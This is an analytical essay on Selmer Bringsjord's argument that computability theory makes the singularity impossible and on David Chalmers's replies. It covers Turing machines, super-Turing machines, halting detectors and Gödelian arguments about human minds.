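# Selmer Bringsjord's "Belief in the Singularity is Logically Brittle" and David Chalmers's reply

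## Chalmers's argument for superintelligence and the computability theory used against it

In "Belief in The Singularity is Logically Brittle," published in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* in 2012, the logician and AI researcher Selmer Bringsjord argues against a paper that the philosopher David Chalmers had published in the same journal two years earlier. Chalmers had concluded that machines far more intelligent than any human will exist within centuries, unless something like a nuclear war or a decision not to build them prevents it. Bringsjord holds that computability theory, the branch of mathematics concerned with what computers can and cannot calculate, refutes Chalmers's argument. Chalmers replied in 2012 with four objections.

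Chalmers first thought about runaway machine intelligence in the early 1990s, as a graduate student in Douglas Hofstadter's AI laboratory at Indiana University. Bringsjord is a professor of computer science and cognitive science at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. According to Wikipedia's *Selmer Bringsjord*, his 1987 doctoral thesis was titled "The Failure of Computationalism". Computationalism is the view that thinking is a kind of computation. He does not object to AI as engineering, and his laboratory's publication list (RAIR Lab, 2022) includes papers on automated theorem proving, self-driving cars and robots that pass a human test of self-consciousness.

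This account of Bringsjord's paper relies on Chalmers's summary in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012). Bringsjord's own wording comes from a companion chapter, "Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic" (held on faith), which he wrote with Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello for *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues.

### From Good to Chalmers

The statistician I. J. Good set out the basic reasoning in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far outdoes every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines than humans can, including machines better than itself, and those could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", and called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

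The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge introduced the word "singularity" in 1983, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized it with a 2005 book. People have since used it for several different things. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, Chalmers (2010) uses it in Good's sense, to mean a rapid rise to intelligence far beyond the human level as each generation of intelligent systems builds a more intelligent one. He distinguishes this from a "speed explosion", in which fast computers design faster ones. He does not count a machine as more intelligent if it does exactly what it did before at twice the speed.

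Most discussion of the idea had taken place on internet forums and in popular books. Chalmers wanted numbered premises, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false. He uses three labels. AI is artificial intelligence at least equal to an average human's. AI+ exceeds the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. In substance the argument runs:

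1. AI will exist before long, absent defeaters.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. So AI++ will exist before too long, absent defeaters.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. "Before too long" covers all three steps together, so it also means within centuries, perhaps with one century added. He chose these limits to be cautious. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2030. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, though he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one half.

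A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create further intelligent systems. Some defeaters are circumstantial, such as a catastrophe or a shortage of resources. Others are motivational, since people or their machines might lose interest or decide not to continue. Chalmers does not count everything that would prevent a singularity as a defeater, because that would make his conclusion nearly trivial. Bringsjord's objection does not appeal to a defeater in this sense, because he denies that the systems have the capacity at all.

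Bringsjord and his co-authors grant in the companion chapter that Chalmers's argument is formally valid, but they restate it. Their version drops the time limits and the defeaters, and it specifies that humans create AI, AI creates AI+, and AI+ creates AI++. Chalmers's second premise doesn't specify a creator, so humans could take the step from AI to AI+ themselves by improving the method that gave them AI. A theorem about what one kind of machine can build therefore bears much more directly on the chapter's version than on the original.

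### Why Chalmers believes the premises

Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise, one of which starts from the brain. Every organ of the body, including the brain, appears to be a machine, meaning a system whose parts interact according to laws. He argues that people will in time be able to emulate the brain by simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. He stipulates that behaviour alone measures intelligence for the purposes of the argument, so an emulation that behaves like an intelligent human counts as AI, whether or not it is conscious.

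His other argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight or design, so humans, who have foresight, should be able to do the same much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out in their comment on the article that the evolution of intelligence may have been extraordinarily lucky. Intelligent observers can only find themselves on planets where intelligence evolved, so its evolution here is poor evidence that it evolves easily. Chalmers accepted in 2012 that such worries, together with the complexity of evolutionary history, make the evolutionary argument secondary, and he relied mainly on the emulation argument.

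The second premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve so that it yields more intelligent systems. Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution seem extendible, since engineers routinely improve programs and learning algorithms. If one of these methods produces AI, AI+ should follow. Biological reproduction is not obviously extendible, because doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation is doubtful too, because past a certain point, copying a brain more accurately does not make the copy smarter. But if emulation comes first, Chalmers expects emulated brains on fast hardware to speed up the search for an extendible method. An opponent could say that humans are already at a limit, either of intelligence itself or of the ability to create it. Chalmers finds that implausible but does not claim to have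 ruled it out.

The third premise is a more precise version of Good's reasoning. AI₁ is the first AI+, AI₀ is its creator, human or artificial, and δ is the difference in intelligence between them. Each later system, AIₙ₊₁, is created by AIₙ and exceeds it in intelligence by at least δ. If every system in the series has a successor, the gains accumulate until the series reaches AI++. Chalmers suggests treating δ as a ratio and AI++ as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as a hundredfold. With a gain of 10 per cent per generation, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations.

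To support the claim that every system has a successor, Chalmers relies on a proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He regards this as the most crucial assumption in the argument, and he describes how it could fail. A gain of 10 per cent might allow only 5 per cent at the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on, in which case intelligence would never rise more than about 21 per cent above its starting point. The thesis could also fail because a more intelligent system might be no better at designing intelligent systems. Chalmers needs it to hold only for some suitable class of systems and for enough steps to reach AI++. Even so, it is the obvious assumption to challenge. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that the growth assumptions behind the singularity are undersupported.

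The argument assumes a scale for comparing the intelligence of different systems. Chalmers admits that the choice of scale matters, since an argument that works on one scale will fail on a suitably compressed one. He requires only that the scale fit ordinary judgements well. He also offers a version that doesn't use a general notion of intelligence. This version needs one capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, and a second capacity that people care about and that increases with the first, such as some kind of reasoning.

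### The 2012 symposium

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* devoted two issues in 2012 to 26 responses to Chalmers. Bringsjord's appeared in the second issue. *The Singularity: Beyond Philosophy of Mind* (Steinhart 2012), in the same issue, discusses the topic's links to metaphysics and the philosophy of religion. Nine contributors were academic philosophers and eight were AI researchers. The rest included a physicist, an economist, a neuroscientist and two writers.

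By Chalmers's rough count, four of the articles wholeheartedly supported the idea that a singularity is likely, and about eleven more leaned that way or discussed it sympathetically. Three were mildly sceptical, and about seven were wholeheartedly sceptical. Only three of the wholeheartedly sceptical articles engaged with his premises in detail: Bringsjord's, one by the AI researcher Drew McDermott, and one by Arkady Plotnitsky, who works in cultural studies.

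Plotnitsky suggested that the brain may be too complex to emulate in the time allowed. Chalmers answered that he had allowed centuries. He guessed that simulating cells and their connections would take one century, the remaining structure a second, and the body and its surroundings a third. McDermott objected that a series of ever-smaller increases approaches a limit. Chalmers replied that δ, by definition, sets a minimum size for each increase. This answers the formal objection, but Chalmers concedes that one can still doubt whether there will always be a successor with the required increase.

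Both of these disagreements are about quantities, and better neuroscience or more experience with AI could shift them. Bringsjord's objection differs because, if it works, no amount of time or engineering will overcome it.

### What a Turing machine can compute

The mathematics behind it goes back to 1936, when Alan Turing described an idealised computer now called a Turing machine. The machine has a tape, divided into squares and as long as the calculation requires, and a head that reads one square at a time. At any moment it is in one of a finite number of states. For each combination of state and symbol, a finite table of rules determines which symbol the head writes, whether the head moves left or right, and which state comes next. When the machine reaches a halting state it stops, and the marks on the tape are its output.

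A machine that adds one, for example, takes a row of strokes as input, with five strokes for the number five. The head moves right until it finds a blank square, writes a stroke there, and halts. More complex tables can do anything a program in a modern programming language can do, though usually very slowly.

A function on the whole numbers is computable if there is a Turing machine that, started with any whole number *n* on its tape, halts with the function's value for *n* on the tape. The definition sets no limit on time or memory, so any function that a fast computer can compute, a slower one can also compute given enough time and memory. Most logicians accept the Church–Turing thesis that Turing machines can carry out every calculation a person could do by following fixed rules step by step. The thesis is not a theorem, because "following fixed rules" is an informal idea.

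Some functions are not computable. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. The proof that this is not computable depends on the fact that a program is a finite string of symbols, so one program can take another, or a copy of itself, as input.

Suppose a program H solves the halting problem. Given a program *p* and an input *x*, H always stops, and it outputs "yes" if *p* halts on *x* and "no" if it does not. A second program, D, takes a program *p* and uses H to determine whether *p* halts when given its own text as input. If H outputs "yes", D loops forever. If H outputs "no", D halts. If D halts when run on its own text, H must have output "no", which means that D does not halt. If D does not halt, H must have output "yes", which means that it does. Both cases are contradictory.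 D is easy to build once H exists, so H cannot exist.

Logicians call this a diagonal proof because it depends on the cases where a program receives its own code as input, which lie along the diagonal of a table with programs down the side and inputs across the top. No one in the debate contests the proof. *Will AI Succeed?*, a draft of the "yes" side of a proposed debate book with Bringsjord on the "no" side, cites the halting problem as a case where a proof of non-computability is generally accepted.

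The theorem rules out only a program that is right about every case, but many programs can still be right about a great many cases. Running a program and waiting solves half of the problem, because you will eventually find out if the program halts. If it never halts, you will wait forever without learning that.

### Turing-level and super-Turing machines

Mathematicians can describe machines that get past this obstacle. An infinite-time Turing machine works like an ordinary one, except that it can complete infinitely many steps and then carry on. Joel Hamkins and Andy Lewis studied these machines in 2000, and Bringsjord and his co-authors use them as an example in the companion chapter. To solve the halting problem for ordinary programs, the machine writes a 0 on a spare square and simulates the program step by step, changing the 0 to a 1 if the program halts. After infinitely many steps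 it reads the square, and a 0 there means the program never halts.

*Supermachines and Superminds* mentions another design, the accelerating Turing machine. Its first step takes half a second, its second a quarter, its third an eighth and so on, so it completes infinitely many steps in one second. Nobody has built either device, and whether physics allows one is an open question. Such machines still could not compute everything, because a version of the diagonal proof shows that no infinite-time machine can solve the halting problem for infinite-time machines.

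Bringsjord's argument uses two classes of machine, which Chalmers summarises as M2, the Turing-level systems, and M3, the super-Turing ones. An M2 machine can compute only what some Turing machine can compute, while an M3 machine can compute at least one function that no Turing machine can, an ability also called hypercomputation. Every laptop and data centre falls within the M2 limit, and is strictly weaker than a full Turing machine because its memory is finite. The numbering suggests an M1 class for these finite machines, which would match the order in *Supermachines and Superminds* (finite machines, Turing machines, machines beyond the Turing limit), but Chalmers mentions no M1.

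The classes sort machines by which functions they can compute at all, while Chalmers's premises rank machines by intelligence. Bringsjord's main argument, that no M2 machine can create an M3 machine, therefore counts against those premises only if AI++ has to be in M3.

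## The argument that computers cannot build machines of a higher class

With its unstated steps filled in, the argument that Chalmers attributes to Bringsjord runs:

1. The first human-level AI will be a Turing-level (M2) machine.
2. An M2 machine cannot create a super-Turing (M3) machine.
3. So every machine in the series that starts from this AI will be M2, however many generations pass.
4. AI++ would have to be M3.
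5. So the series never reaches AI++, and at least one of Chalmers's premises is false.

Step 3 follows from the first two by mathematical induction. Step 4 does not appear in Chalmers's summary, but he accuses Bringsjord of assuming it. Which premise fails depends on whether AI+ has to be M3. If AI+ can be M2 and only AI++ has to be M3, the third premise is false. If AI+ already has to be M3, the second premise is false, provided that humans can't build an M3 machine either.

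### Why a program cannot write its way out of its class

Step 2 has a short proof if "create" means "write a program". The proof uses a universal machine, a Turing machine that takes the text of any program and an input, and runs the program on that input. General-purpose computers do the same within the limits of their memory.

Let A be a program that writes another program, B. Let C be a third program that takes an input *x*, runs A until A has written B, then runs B on *x* and outputs B's answer. C is an ordinary program, and it agrees with B on every input, so a Turing machine can compute whatever B computes. If B solved the halting problem, C would solve it too, which is impossible for a Turing machine.

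Adding more generations does not produce a machine of a higher class. Suppose A₀ writes A₁, A₁ writes A₂, and so on. A single program can take a number *n* and an input *x*, work through the series until it has the text of Aₙ, and run Aₙ on *x*. Every Aₙ is therefore in M2. The proof does not depend on how clever A is, so it also applies to a superintelligent A.

The argument assumes that a universal machine can run whatever A writes. A device that can only print one fixed page of text is far below a Turing machine in computational power, but the page could contain a universal program, which someone could then load onto a computer. Similarly, an ordinary computer can print the rule table of an infinite-time Turing machine that solves the halting problem, because the table is finite. It can't run the table, because that takes infinitely many steps. The theorem limits what a machine can compute,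 whether directly or by running the programs it writes, but it doesn't similarly limit the designs a machine can write down for other hardware.

Bringsjord restated the argument in a 2022 interview, Mind Matters' *What AI Machines Won't Be Able to Achieve*. He called the singularity "a mathematical impossibility" because "a machine at one level cannot create a machine at another level". Without that theorem, he said, any proven limit on a class of machines would be meaningless, because the machines could build smarter helpers whose results would count as their own. This is correct for programs, and it restates the proof above, in which whatever B does counts as something C does. The claim is too strong as a general statement about creating machines, as the device with the fixed page shows.

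The word "level" also changes meaning in the interview. It refers to intelligence in Good's scenario but to computational class in the theorem, and Bringsjord does not argue that the two coincide.

### Differences in intelligence within M2

Chalmers first denies step 4. He writes that intelligence does not "supervene on computational class", which means that two systems in the same class can differ in intelligence. If humans are in M2, then so is the whole range from mice through apes and ordinary people to Einstein. The gap between a mouse and Einstein, which is the size of gap that defines AI++, therefore fits within the class, and Bringsjord gives no reason to think that any human is close to the highest intelligence possible in it.

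This doesn't prove that M2 has room for a second such gap. Chalmers thinks there is plenty of room, but to block the argument he only needs to show that Bringsjord hasn't ruled it out. Human intelligence might be close to a ceiling for another reason, perhaps because the problems that matter get harder very quickly. Someone who believes this would need evidence about those problems, which the theorem doesn't provide.

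Computational class is also a poor measure of intelligence because it ranks a home computer from 1980, given unlimited memory, at least as high as the largest data centre. Bringsjord can still define intelligence as computational class, which makes step 4 much easier to defend. But the conclusion would then be irrelevant to whether machines will far surpass people at science, engineering or strategy, which is what Good and Chalmers were writing about. Chalmers likewise objects that a conception of intelligence so far from the ordinary one has no bearing on his argument.

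Bringsjord could try to support step 4 by adding that humans are M3, so anything more intelligent would have to be M3 too. But then an M2 machine would presumably never reach even the human level, and Chalmers's argument would fail at its first premise, without any need to consider AI++. The main argument adds to this objection only if humans are in M2, which is when step 4 has the least support.

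### Building a super-Turing machine out of physical parts

In his second reply, Chalmers denies step 2. He argues that computability theory rules out only creation that uses nothing beyond the AI's internal resources and its digital inputs and outputs. If super-Turing processes are possible in our world, an M2 machine might observe and manipulate them. It could then send out a series of computable commands that use those external processes to assemble an M3 machine.

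For example, suppose there were a crystal that glows when struck *n* times if the *n*th program on some standard list halts, and otherwise stays dark. Nobody has any reason to believe in such a crystal, but if it existed, a robot running an ordinary program could dig it up and attach a hammer and a light sensor to make a device that solves the halting problem. Computability theory doesn't rule out any particular sequence of movements by the robot, because the sequence is a finite list of commands, and a program can simply contain any finite list. The proof of step 2 fails here because C has no way to run the crystal.

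The device would work even though the robot that built it, being an M2 machine, has no general way to confirm the device's reports that a program never halts. This limits what the robot could prove. But the robot might still have good evidence that the device works, just as physicists trust an instrument because they have a theory of it and it has passed many tests.

The larger weakness is that the reply depends on whether super-Turing processes are physically possible. If they aren't, nobody can build an M3 machine, and step 2 is true of physical machines, though because of physics rather than mathematics. Bringsjord's conclusion would then follow if step 4 were true. The second reply therefore shows that computability theory alone can't establish step 2, while the first reply defeats the argument whether or not super-Turing processes are possible.

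### A halting detector that writes a better one

A small example shows how a machine can build a better machine of the same class. A program, D₁, takes another program and an input, and runs that program on the input for up to 1,000 steps. If the program halts in that time, D₁ answers "halts". Otherwise, it answers "unknown". D₁ is never wrong, but it often answers "unknown".

D₁ can write a successor, D₂, by copying its own text and changing 1,000 to 2,000. D₂ detects everything that D₁ detects, since a program that halts within 1,000 steps also halts within 2,000. It also detects programs that D₁ misses, such as one that counts to 1,500, taking one step per number, and then stops. D₂ can double the limit again to write D₃, and so on. By the eleventh program, the limit is 1,024,000 steps. For every program that halts, some detector in the series will detect it, but no single detector detects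 all of them. Every detector in the series is M2.

Bringsjord remarked in the 2022 interview that Good's reasoning, stated rigorously, is a mathematical induction. Step 3 of his own argument is also an induction. Both inductions hold in the detector series, where each machine is better than the one before it and is still M2.

In *Programmer*, an excerpt from his chapter in the 2023 book *Minding the Brain*, the programmer Winston Ewert argues that a series like this can't exist. He considers partial halting detectors, which give the right answer in some cases but not all, and holds that the only way to obtain an accurate one is to use a more powerful one. Humans use their own strong ability to detect halting when they design and check AI systems, he says, so they can only produce systems weaker than themselves. He concludes that an AI system likewise can't build a detector slightly better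 than its own, so "the singularity will not occur". He also infers that the human mind must ultimately come from a non-computational intelligence, because a series of ever more powerful detectors has to end somewhere.

D₁ is a counterexample to the general claim because it writes D₂, which is more powerful. Checking D₂ does not require a stronger detector. D₂ answers "halts" only after it has run a program to the end, so a reader can see from D₂'s text that it will never be wrong.

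A defender of Ewert might say that D₁ already had all the power of D₂, since it could write D₂ and then run it. The proof of step 2 uses the same reasoning. If "power" includes everything a program could achieve through its successors, then no program can write a more powerful one. But in that sense of "power", the claim doesn't rule out a singularity, because the later machines would still outperform the earlier ones.

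### Whether the gain is only speed

Bringsjord could also answer with a point he made in the Mind Matters interview. Once the class is fixed, he said, a believer in the singularity can appeal only to speed, and speed isn't intelligence. Nobody admires Aristotle for working quickly, or knows how long he took to invent logic. Picasso painted very fast, but that doesn't make him better than Rembrandt. Proust could spend a long time on one sentence, and readers don't think less of him for it.

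This has some force against D₂, which does what D₁ does for twice as long. Someone with a computer twice as fast could raise the limit to 2,000 without waiting any longer for an answer. But a successor could also record each complete configuration as it runs a program: the state, the position of the head and everything on the tape. If a configuration repeats, the program is in a loop and will never halt, because the same configuration always leads to the same next step. The successor can then answer "never halts", which D₁ can't do at any speed or with any step limit.

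D₁ as described would not find this test. But another M2 program could find one like it by going through candidate tests in order of length and keeping a test once it found a formal proof that the test never gives a wrong answer. The search might be hopelessly slow, but nothing in computability theory rules it out. Machines in the same class can therefore differ in how good their programs are, as well as in speed. Bringsjord makes much the same point earlier in the interview, where he criticises forecasts based on faster chips as a "hardware fetish". He says the harder problem is to work out which processes the hardware should run.

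Bringsjord and his co-authors develop the speed objection further in their chapter in Eden and colleagues. They ask believers to state the difference between human intelligence and AI+ in terms of the functions each class of machine can compute, and they report finding no such statement in the literature. They anticipate the answer that ultraintelligent machines would play better chess than any human, solve more of the hard logic problems that overwhelm people, or score higher on intelligence tests, but this does not impress them. An algorithm for perfect chess already exists, since one can in principle follow every line of play to its end. They would not call aliens ultraintelligent for playing perfectly on hardware fast enough to run it. They also expected that computers would soon be able to coordinate every vehicle on the planet, and they regard such machines as fast processors with a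 rather trivial function.

The chess case is persuasive because the aliens use a method that humans already have. It would be much less persuasive if they had discovered a new method that made its user unbeatable and was short enough for a person to learn. The force of the demand for a difference in functions depends on what counts as a difference. The detector with the loop test computes a different function from D₁, so a more intelligent M2 machine can meet the demand if a difference between two programs is enough. If the difference has to be between computational classes, the demand presupposes step 4.

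Chalmers partly agrees with Bringsjord about speed. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described a speed explosion in 1985, and Chalmers quotes a short 1996 version by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI. In Yudkowsky's version, computing speed doubles after every two years of work, measured in the workers' subjective time. Once AIs do the work, the first doubling takes two years. The AIs then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, for a total of four years. Chalmers treats the speed explosion and the intelligence explosion as logically independent, so an objection to counting speed as intelligence does not affect his main argument.

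Taken literally, Yudkowsky's series would contradict the claim that speed never changes a machine's class. The computer's speed would double infinitely many times in four years, making it an accelerating Turing machine, which belongs to class M3. Any physical limit on speed prevents this, and the class stays the same at every finite speed.

Vernor Vinge defends the importance of speed more directly in his comment on the chapter in Eden and colleagues. He agrees that the software of 2012, run extremely fast, would be an absurd candidate for superintelligence. He instead considers greatly speeding up a computer that could pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which a judge converses with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. In 1993 he had called the result "weak superhumanity", using "weak" because he expected true superhuman intelligence to involve much more than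 speed.

At a thousand times human speed, such a mind would get through forty years of thinking in about fifteen days. Given an hour to answer a hard question, it could do the equivalent of six weeks' uninterrupted thinking. Speed affects which problems a mind can solve in the time it has, even if it isn't what people mean by intelligence. Bringsjord could reply that some problems will defeat a mediocre thinker however long it has. But his examples are all people who finished their work, and Proust could not have finished his novel if it had taken him a thousand years. Vinge suspects that most people find it harder to accept that a mind equivalent to a human one could run on a computer at all.

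## The argument that human minds exceed ordinary computers

Bringsjord's secondary argument is against Chalmers's first premise, that human-level AI will exist. In Chalmers's summary, humans are in M3 while AI can only be in M2, so AI can never reach the human level. The argument also depends on the assumption that building AI is itself a Turing-level process, so that the theorem about creating machines of a higher class applies to human engineers as well as to their machines.

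This argument, like the main one, depends on a link between class and intelligence. A human life contains finitely many questions and answers, and an ordinary program can store any finite list of answers. So an M2 machine might be able to do everything an M3 human does in a lifetime. Bringsjord accepts something close to this. In a 2024 podcast interview, Multiverses' *Hypercomputation*, he predicted that over finite periods only expert investigators will be able to distinguish AI from people, although its intelligence will never reach the human level. Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour, so by making this prediction Bringsjord grants much of Chalmers's first premise.

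### What a super-Turing mind would be

The companion chapter's example is the infinite-time Turing machine. *Infinite Time Turing Machines* (Hamkins and Lewis, 2000) adds one rule to those of an ordinary Turing machine, which applies after steps 1, 2, 3 and so on have all taken place. The head returns to the first square and the machine enters a special "limit" state. A square whose symbol eventually stopped changing keeps that symbol, and a square that switched between 0 and 1 forever gets a 1. The machine then continues with ordinary steps and can reach further limits later.

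The machine needs one limit to solve the halting problem for ordinary programs. With more limits, it can decide any statement of arithmetic. For instance, to find out whether infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, it takes each whole number in turn and searches the larger numbers for such a pair. There are infinitely many searches, and each one that fails takes infinitely many steps, but the machine can finish them all.

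Hamkins and Lewis asked what is mathematically possible, whether or not physics allows it. In a later article, also called *Infinite Time Turing Machines*, Hamkins describes a physical version that some physicists have studied. A mathematician boards a rocket and leaves graduate students on Earth to look for an example of some rare kind of number. They and their successors search forever, and will send a radio signal if they find one. The rocket accelerates towards the speed of light so that the endless search takes a finite time for the mathematician. The rocket would have to accelerate without limit, and nothing in the scenario suggests how a brain could achieve the same result.

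Bringsjord told Multiverses that human hypercomputation is unconscious and happens when people tax their minds enough. He also said that a brain making serious use of the real numbers would be hypercomputing. But an ordinary computer can calculate π to any number of digits, so continuous quantities alone are not enough. A brain would gain extra power only if its behaviour depended on unlimited precision in some quantity, but nerve cells are noisy.

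### Reasoning about infinity

Bringsjord and Michael Zenzen defended the claim at book length in *Superminds* (2003), whose subtitle begins "People Harness Hypercomputation". In the Mind Matters interview, Bringsjord based the claim on the mathematics of infinite sets. He said that an algorithm is finite, so nobody can put an infinite object into one, yet Gödel and others have reasoned successfully about enormous infinite sets. In 2024 he gave a simpler example, the infinitely long statement "P₁ or P₂ or P₃…", with one clause for each whole number. If the statement is true and P₁₉ is false, a person can see at once that the statement is still true with P₁₉ crossed out.

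The inference is valid, but it doesn't take infinitely many steps. A program can represent the long statement as "there is a number *n* for which Pₙ is true", and a short rule then gives "there is such a number other than 19". Cantor's proof that there are more real numbers than whole numbers is also a finite text, which a computer can check line by line. Bringsjord anticipates this reply and expects machines to succeed with such finite expressions, but he thinks this success leaves out what the expressions mean to a person, who genuinely grasps the infinite. Even if he is right, this is a claim about understanding, and the secondary argument depends on a claim about which functions people can compute.

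In 2022 Bringsjord challenged anyone who considers this work algorithmic to produce the algorithm, so that AI could contribute to mathematics alongside people. "It's never happened," he said. AI systems on ordinary hardware now prove new theorems, including theorems about infinite structures, so this part of his argument no longer holds.

Bringsjord has also argued from software development. No Turing machine can decide, for every pair of programs, whether the two compute the same function, and he says that good developers deal with this problem all the time. But they deal with particular pairs of programs, mostly written by people who wanted them to be intelligible. He denies that developers are just lucky in the cases they meet, but they could be skilled and still fail on most of the long, contrived programs that make the general problem uncomputable.

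Bringsjord once put a more general point to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI. Turing machines can compute only a tiny fraction of all the functions on the whole numbers. Bringsjord found it very odd that minds limited to computing those functions could prove theorems about the rest. But proving something about a function is much easier than computing it. A person can prove in a paragraph that no program solves the halting problem, without having to solve it themselves.

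### The Gödelian argument

In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas published the best-known argument that minds exceed machines, and the physicist Roger Penrose revived it in 1989. It concerns formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules of proof that a program can apply. For any such system F that covers basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence, G(F), that amounts to "F does not prove this sentence". Suppose F is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation. If F proved G(F), it could also prove that it had done so, which is the negation of G(F). So a consistent F does not prove G(F), and G(F) is therefore true.

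The argument applies this to a mathematician:

1. Suppose that F proves exactly those statements of arithmetic that she can establish.
2. She knows that her own reasoning is consistent, so she knows that F is consistent.
3. She can therefore establish G(F) by the reasoning above.
4. F cannot prove G(F).
5. So F does not capture what she can establish, which contradicts step 1. F could have been any formal system, so no Turing machine matches her.

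In Penrose's version, which Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* quotes in summary, the mathematician adds to F the assumption that she is F. She then reasons about the Gödel sentence of this enlarged system. She relies on her confidence in her own soundness, so she doesn't have to examine F's axioms.

Against Professional Philosophy's *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025) sets out the argument's assumptions. The mathematician must be idealised, so that she never endorses a false statement of the relevant kind, or is at least entitled to trust the system in question. She must be able to reflect on that system well enough to derive its Gödel sentence. Her opponent must be proposing one fixed machine, because a machine that someone keeps strengthening could gain each new Gödel sentence in turn.

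The standard objection is to step 2. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* explains, Lucas's argument fails if people can't establish that human minds are consistent. Without step 2, the mathematician can establish only that *if* F is consistent, then G(F) is true, and F can prove that too. Being confident that a system is consistent isn't enough. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, trusted his axioms until Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from them. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, including its own Gödel sentence, so anyone who had applied steps 2 and 3 to Frege's system would have accepted a falsehood.

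Gödel's second incompleteness theorem makes the difficulty worse, because it shows that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. If the mathematician is a consistent machine, she can't prove that she is consistent, however certain she feels. Someone who thinks the mathematician is a machine therefore has no reason to grant step 2. A defender could answer that people know their own consistency in some way other than by proof, but would then have to explain what that way is and why a machine couldn't use it.

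In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995), Chalmers finds two Gödelian arguments in Penrose's second book on the subject and considers the neglected one more interesting. In his 2012 reply, he refers Bringsjord to that analysis and says that Gödelian arguments fail. *A Note on the Lucas Argument* calls Lucas's original argument "a thoroughly dead horse".

Bringsjord largely agrees about the original argument. He thinks Penrose reached the right conclusion by poor reasoning, and he told Multiverses that Gödel's incompleteness result was a "terrible" one to exploit. The result applies only to finitary systems with decidable axioms, and he notes that Gödel himself would not accept naive inferences from it that the mind is superior. Bringsjord has proposed replacement arguments.

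*The modal argument for hypercomputing minds* (2004) argues that people can compute more than Turing machines can. A mathematical reviewer reduced the argument to three steps: no Turing machine can solve the halting problem; a person could solve it, since we can imagine someone performing infinitely many steps in a finite time; so people's computational ability exceeds that of Turing machines. The reviewer remarked that a person might find this unconvincing. The conclusion doesn't follow, because the term "Turing machine" specifies limits on what a thing can compute and "person" does not. Similarly, a two-storey house can't have three storeys, and the mayor's house could have had three, but it doesn't follow that the mayor's house has more than two. At most, the argument shows that being a person is not the same as being a Turing machine, which leaves open what actual people can compute.

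The other replacement is *A new Gödelian argument for hypercomputing minds* (2005), which uses the busy beaver function. For each number *n*, this function gives the largest number of marks that a Turing machine with *n* states can print on a blank tape before halting. It grows faster than any function a Turing machine can compute. The paper's abstract describes the argument as "intended to be formidable, not conclusive". People have worked out the first few values, but an ordinary program could store those. To show that people hypercompute, Bringsjord must show that they can always find the next value, and success with a few small machines is weak evidence of that.

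### Supposing that humans are super-Turing

The companion chapter claims less than the secondary argument does. It supposes that humans are something like infinite-time Turing machines, and that both AI and the process of creating it are Turing-level. These suppositions are mutually consistent and imply that AI never reaches the human level. The chapter concludes that Chalmers's first premise is not certain.

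That conclusion is correct, but Chalmers never said that the premise was certain. In his 2010 article, he wrote only that the balance of considerations favoured it. If Bringsjord's suppositions are consistent, the premise isn't a truth of logic, but almost no prediction is. To show that the premise is false, he needs the suppositions to be true.

Chalmers's third reply is that there is little reason to think humans are in M3, and that Bringsjord's 2012 paper gives no argument for it. The futurist Michael Anissimov goes further in a comment printed with the companion chapter, arguing that decades of cognitive science and a preference for simple explanations favour treating the brain as a massively parallel Turing machine. He says that cognitive scientists almost universally regard intelligence as a collection of fuzzy algorithms, and that, by the Church–Turing thesis, a Turing machine can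 run any algorithm. He compares the opposing view to earlier beliefs that humans stand apart from the animals.

Anissimov takes the chapter to assert what it only supposes. His use of the Church–Turing thesis also adds little, because the thesis covers only procedures that follow fixed rules, and Bringsjord denies that all thinking follows such rules. Bringsjord calls such reasoning circular, but the evidence from cognitive science is not, because researchers might have failed to find algorithms behind perception, memory or language. They have found many plausible ones, which makes a computational account of the rest of the mind more likely but does not prove it.

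William Rapaport, a computer scientist who has debated Bringsjord for years, argues in *Will AI Succeed?* that computability is a mathematical notion, so only a logical or mathematical argument could prove that some part of cognition isn't computable. No such argument has won general acceptance. He concludes that there is no known logical reason why AI won't succeed, which is a weaker claim than saying that it will. Bringsjord replied in 2024 that AI researchers can't keep promising imminent success forever. That may be a fair criticism of forecasters who kept missing their dates, but missed dates can't show that a function is uncomputable.

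### Using the same processes in a machine

In his fourth reply, Chalmers grants for the sake of argument that humans are in M3. If humans are natural systems, then nature contains non-computational processes that support human intelligence, and engineers might use those processes in an artificial system. Chalmers's second reply to the main argument was open to the objection that super-Turing processes may not exist. Bringsjord can't raise that objection here, because his premise that humans are in M3 implies that such processes do exist, at least if minds are physical. If the premise is true, parents also already create M3 minds without solving any uncomputable problem.

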